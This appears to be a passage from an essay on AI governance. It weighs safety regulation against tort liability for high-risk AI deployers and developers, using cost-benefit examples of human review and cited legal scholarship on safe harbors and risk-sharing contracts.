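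Deployers of high-risk AI systems are often closer to the last row, because many have few assets and many of the people they harm will never sue. When review is cheap, the regulator needs to know less about each deployer. Requiring review wastes $1.5 million a year at a deployer that could cause only a $100 million loss, but gains $48 million a year at one that could cause a $10 billion loss. If neither kind would otherwise keep reviewers and the regulator cannot tell them apart, requiring review from all of them is worthwhile as long as more than about 3% could cause the larger loss.

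Shavell also considered the case where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. A standard can then correct companies that underestimate the risk, as Knight Capital probably did.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, take a similar view of AI developers and would probably prefer regulation to liability if they had to choose. Besides the problems of proof and of losses larger than a company's assets, they note that judges sometimes limit liability because its size seems unfair, and that cases can take years or decades. They also describe a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies that most underestimate the danger of their models release them most eagerly and are least affected by higher damages.

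They still want to keep liability. Courts can judge new practices case by case while regulators are still writing rules, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Breaking a safety rule also makes a company easier to sue, which gives it another reason to comply. That extra reason matters for human review, where inspectors can't easily see breaches.

The harder question is whether a company that meets the standard should be safe from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable courts can discourage companies from doing useful things. They conclude that complying with a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Ball suggests similar compromises, in which developers would accept a regulator or follow industry best practices in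 exchange for protection from lawsuits.

Ball's more ambitious idea is to let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and their business customers. Companies that took part would be protected from other claims. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but since outsiders would have no say in them, lawmakers would have to set the minimum compensation. For catastrophes, which Ball does not intend these contracts to cover, he suggests narrow technical standards or, in the long term, collective insurance with federal support, like the nuclear scheme.

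Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that protection for compliant companies would stop safety practices from improving. In the earlier example, upgrading from spot checks to full review costs $1.5 million a year and lowers the chance of the $10 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. A company that expects to pay $1 billion of the loss would upgrade, because doing so cuts its expected loss by $2 million a year. If the law required only spot checks and protected any company that did them, the company would save nothing by upgrading and would stop at spot checks. Society would lose $18.5 million a year on average. To prevent this, a regulator offering such protection would have to require full review from the start, and would need to know in advance that it is worth its cost.
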